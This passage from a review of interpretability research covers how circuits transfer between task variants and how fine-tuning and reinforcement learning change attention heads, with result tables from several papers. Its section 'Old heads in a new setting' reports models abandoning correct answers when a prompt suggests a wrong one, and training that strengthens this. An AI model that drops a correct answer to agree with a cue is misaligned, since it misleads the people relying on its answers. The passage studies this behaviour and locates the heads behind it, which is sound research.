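The circuit from the mixed data was mostly a combination of the separate circuits for the two tasks, even though it looks like one mechanism for both. Nearly all its connections also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A single circuit for "addition" could be a similar mixture.

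Researchers can check for this by finding a circuit on one part of a task and testing it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao did so for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and with three, in three models. They counted how often each circuit also worked on the other variant:

| Task | Both worked | One worked | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
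| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuits for repeated sequences always transferred both ways, which fits the evidence that induction works on almost any token. By contrast, Qwen 2.5 7B's circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that object but 0.27 on the eighth. When only one circuit of a pair transfers, it may be the more general one, or the two mechanisms may just overlap.

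*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) measures how much a model's circuit changes between parts of a task. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, more consistent circuits predict better performance on longer inputs and on new combinations of familiar elements.

The result of such a check depends partly on circuit size, because a large enough circuit will recur in almost every example, whatever the mechanism. When Li and Subramani counted the top 30% of heads and MLP layers for each example instead of the top 10%, the share that recurred across examples rose from 89% to 98% with one of their methods.

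A model can use the same components for different methods, as the character-labelling model did when it changed strategy but kept its second-layer heads. Different components can also carry out the same method, for example when a backup head takes over. If the components change between two groups of inputs, that is therefore a reason to test the groups separately, by copying internal values from one to the other and checking whether the answers change as they would if both groups shared a mechanism.

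## What does further training change in a model's heads?

Language models first learn from large amounts of ordinary text, and heads with specialised jobs form during this stage. Developers then train the model further, for example on conversations or maths problems. Further training can't add heads, because the model's design fixes how many there are. When researchers describe a head as new, they mean it had little effect on a task before this training and has more afterwards.

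Further training could also strengthen heads that already did the job, or change the situations in which the model relies on them. We would expect each kind of change to affect other tasks differently:

| What training changes | What we would expect elsewhere |
|---|---|
| It strengthens heads that several tasks share | Other tasks that need the same step also improve |
| It recruits heads for patterns in the training data | Little improvement, and perhaps damage to whatever those heads did before |
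| It changes when the model relies on existing heads | An old behaviour, good or bad, appears in a new setting without any examples of it |

These are only rough expectations, since a newly recruited head can still be part of a general mechanism.

### Better versions of the same heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with something like "Box F contains the". They found 72 heads in the original model that could do this task as well as the full model when every other head was ablated. They then tested the same 72 heads in three versions of the model with further training:

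| Further training | Full model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% |
| Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

After arithmetic training, the 72 heads did better than the whole original model. Some find the position of the right object, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a third group uses it to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from an arithmetic-trained model into the original, the original became about as accurate as the trained model.

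The arithmetic-trained models also used more heads. Their circuits had 175, including most of the original 72, and the added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so training enlarged the circuit without changing its method. The training data contained sums and no boxes, so the improvement carried over to a different task, presumably because arithmetic also requires fetching the right item from the prompt.

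### New heads in models that learn to reason

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached a different conclusion about models trained to write out long solutions to maths problems. They compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, this is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and learns from a reward. They used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and gives answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, the score

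$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, it scores about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

Park and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model. They estimated how much each connection between components affects the output by multiplying two things: how much the connection's signal changes between two prompts, and how sensitive the output is to that change. They kept the strongest connections as the circuit, and counted a head as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the original circuit had 56 heads. Further training added these:

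| Further training | New heads |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation | 32 |
| SFT on worked maths solutions | 34 |
| GRPO on problems from the same dataset | 19 |
| GRPO on school maths problems (GSM8K) | 20 |

Distillation kept about two thirds of the original circuit's heads and all its MLP layers. During SFT, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most of them stayed. During GRPO, heads joined the circuit and dropped out again, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The researchers describe this as a search in which training keeps the heads that help. But when they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO added many heads after step 500 and looked more like SFT, so the contrast may depend on the model.

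To test whether the new heads matter, they set the output of five to ten heads at a time to zero in the distilled models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, including on AMC, an easier competition:

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
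| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

This is weak evidence that the new heads do the reasoning. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is about one problem. The larger model solved about four more problems without its new heads. In the smaller model, the trivia heads mattered far more than the new ones. In a pilot test that replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros, removing new heads and removing original heads both lowered the smaller model's AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

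Removing a few of the heads that SFT had added to the circuit did much more damage, cutting scores from 13.3 on AIME, 38.5 on AMC and 56.0 on a third maths test to almost zero. But those starting scores are the same as the original model's, so the heads seem to have been essential before SFT, even though they were not yet part of the circuit.

The choice of prompts may explain part of this. Park and colleagues found each circuit by comparing how the original model starts an answer ("To determine the") with how a reasoning model starts one ("Okay, so I have this problem"). Some of the new heads may therefore help the model begin in the new style rather than solve the problem.

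### What the models gained and lost

SFT and GRPO each helped on some problems and hurt on others. In the first 100 to 200 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, the AIME score rose from 13 to about 20 and the score on the third maths test rose from 56 to about 67, but later training reversed part of these gains. On one AIME problem that the original model had solved, the SFT model found the right answer, 540, then kept calculating and ended with a wrong one. The GRPO model chose a sound method for the same problem but made a sign error.

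Park and colleagues tried to reproduce such trade-offs by changing the strength of the GRPO heads in the original model. Multiplying the heads' output by 1.3 lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised the score on the third test from 56 to 60. Halving it also lowered the AIME score to 3.3 and raised the score on the third test to 63. Since opposite changes had similar effects, we can't conclude that these heads simply help with one test and hurt another.

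### Are there heads for thinking?

Some models let the user turn written-out reasoning on or off. Park and colleagues compared the two modes in Qwen3-8B and found no heads that it used only when thinking was on. With thinking off, the circuit contained many extra heads. They then removed some of those:

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 |
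| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 |
| Thinking off, some extra heads removed | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 |

The extra heads seem to hinder the model on the hardest problems, but they may also help it try different approaches. With up to 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the unmodified model solved slightly more problems than the modified one.

A model can score very differently with thinking on while using much the same heads, because it writes down intermediate steps that those heads can read later. The ability to reason at length therefore doesn't need a separate set of heads.

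A few heads may still specialise in detecting whether thinking is on or off. Developers can turn thinking off by putting an empty thinking block in the prompt. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that only five to seven heads in each model give this block at least 10% of their attention, while about 90% of heads give it less than 1%. The effect of reinforcement learning on the models' responses passes through heads that attend to the block.

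### Do the most important heads change?

When a prompt says that the Colosseum is in Berlin and then asks where it is, a model can answer from the prompt or from memory. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and measured how often it followed the prompt in such conflicts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conflicting examples raised the rate from 56% to 62%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it from 56% to 65%. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the rate from 59% to 96%.

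In six of the nine trained models, every head was removed in turn to find the eight that mattered most in each. Seven or eight of these were also among the top eight in the starting model. The top eight heads for recalling facts from memory were entirely different, so the overlap isn't just due to some heads being important for everything.

The starting model's residual stream also contains a direction that separates following the prompt from following memory. Adding this direction to the starting model produced 35% of DPO's gain without any training, and subtracting it from the trained models removed much of their gain. This suggests that training mostly strengthened something the starting model already had, although that model had already learned to follow instructions, and new heads outside the top eight could have contributed.

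GRPO made the model better at answering questions about a text, the task it rewarded. The improvement barely carried over to the closely related situation where a text contradicted the model's memory, and the model followed such texts about as often as before.

These results can be reconciled with the new heads in *Thinking Sparks!*. Suppose a circuit includes every head whose importance is above 0.10, and training has these invented effects:

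| Head | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Head A is the most important head both before and after further training, so a list of top heads shows no change. Comparing the whole circuits makes head B look new and head C look lost, though neither changed much.

Large circuits can also overlap by chance. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The circuit kept 52% of its original heads after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The model learned the new task faster with SFT but lost more of its earlier abilities. However, the circuit after SFT contained 265 of the model's 576 heads, and a random set of that size would include, on average, 46% of the original circuit. A random set the size of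 the 296-head circuit after reinforcement learning would include 51%. The reinforcement-learning model also started from the SFT model, so if the difference is real, it must have gone back to using some heads that SFT had dropped.

Other evidence suggests that heads change more than the rest of the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during SFT in *Navigating by Old Maps*. The attention parts changed much more than the MLP layers, even on a pronoun task that the model already did well. Their measure sums changes in the strength of every connection, so it counts strengthened heads as well as replaced ones, but they report that many important components of the pronoun circuit were different afterwards. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) finds that circuits mostly gain components in the middle and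 later layers and change little in the early ones.

This matters when training only the parts of a model that a task uses. When Chen and colleagues trained only the components that had mattered for arithmetic before training, the results were no better than with the same number of randomly chosen components. Choosing components from the circuit that formed during ordinary training worked better, but finding that circuit requires training the model once first.

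### Old heads in a new setting

Training on harmless examples can bring out a behaviour that the examples don't contain. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that included a cue towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often abandoned a correct answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs without the cue reversed 69 to 92% of these changes across four kinds of cue. Doing the same with random heads reversed at most 8%.

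Most models already followed such cues in plain text before any chat training. In chat format, they rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for cues to change. Gupta and colleagues trained the original Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads found in Meta's own chat version reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers.

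Part of this effect occurs without further training. On one set of questions, the original model chose the cued answer 22% of the time, but 69% of the time when eight ordinary chat turns came before the question. The same text without the chat roles didn't increase the effect of cues.

Copying the original query and output weights of these heads into a chat model left it giving in about as often, so the difference between the models must come mostly from elsewhere, such as the information that reaches the heads. Reinforcement learning then made the cues more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after reinforcement learning moved each version's response to a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. These heads play only a modest part when the model writes free-form answers, so the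 explanation may not cover flattery or agreement in ordinary conversation.

### When related tasks share heads

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, tested more directly how far training on one task helps with another. They trained small transformers with 36 heads to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and the models failed on longer numbers. The researchers then trained new models on addition together with two partial tasks that used up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. For 27 + 15, the first task gives 32, and the second marks a carry from the units.

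The best of these models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although they had trained on full addition problems of only up to 16 digits. Beyond 32 digits, accuracy was low. Training models to copy the first number from longer sums didn't help, so seeing longer inputs was not enough alone.

To see whether the tasks used the same heads, Cai and colleagues ablated each head and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. In most of the related pairs they studied, the ability to handle longer inputs transferred better at points in training when the two tasks relied on more similar heads. This is a correlation, and the results varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their starting weights. Even in the successful runs, the models could extend addition only to the lengths the partial tasks had covered, so they hadn't learned a method that works at every length.

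Shared heads also help predict how well artificial training data prepares a language model for real documents. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, trained models on three tasks that require finding and combining details in long texts. Training on artificial texts produced many of the same retrieval heads as training on real ones, and models that had more of those heads did better on the real tasks. Training on real data still gave the best results.
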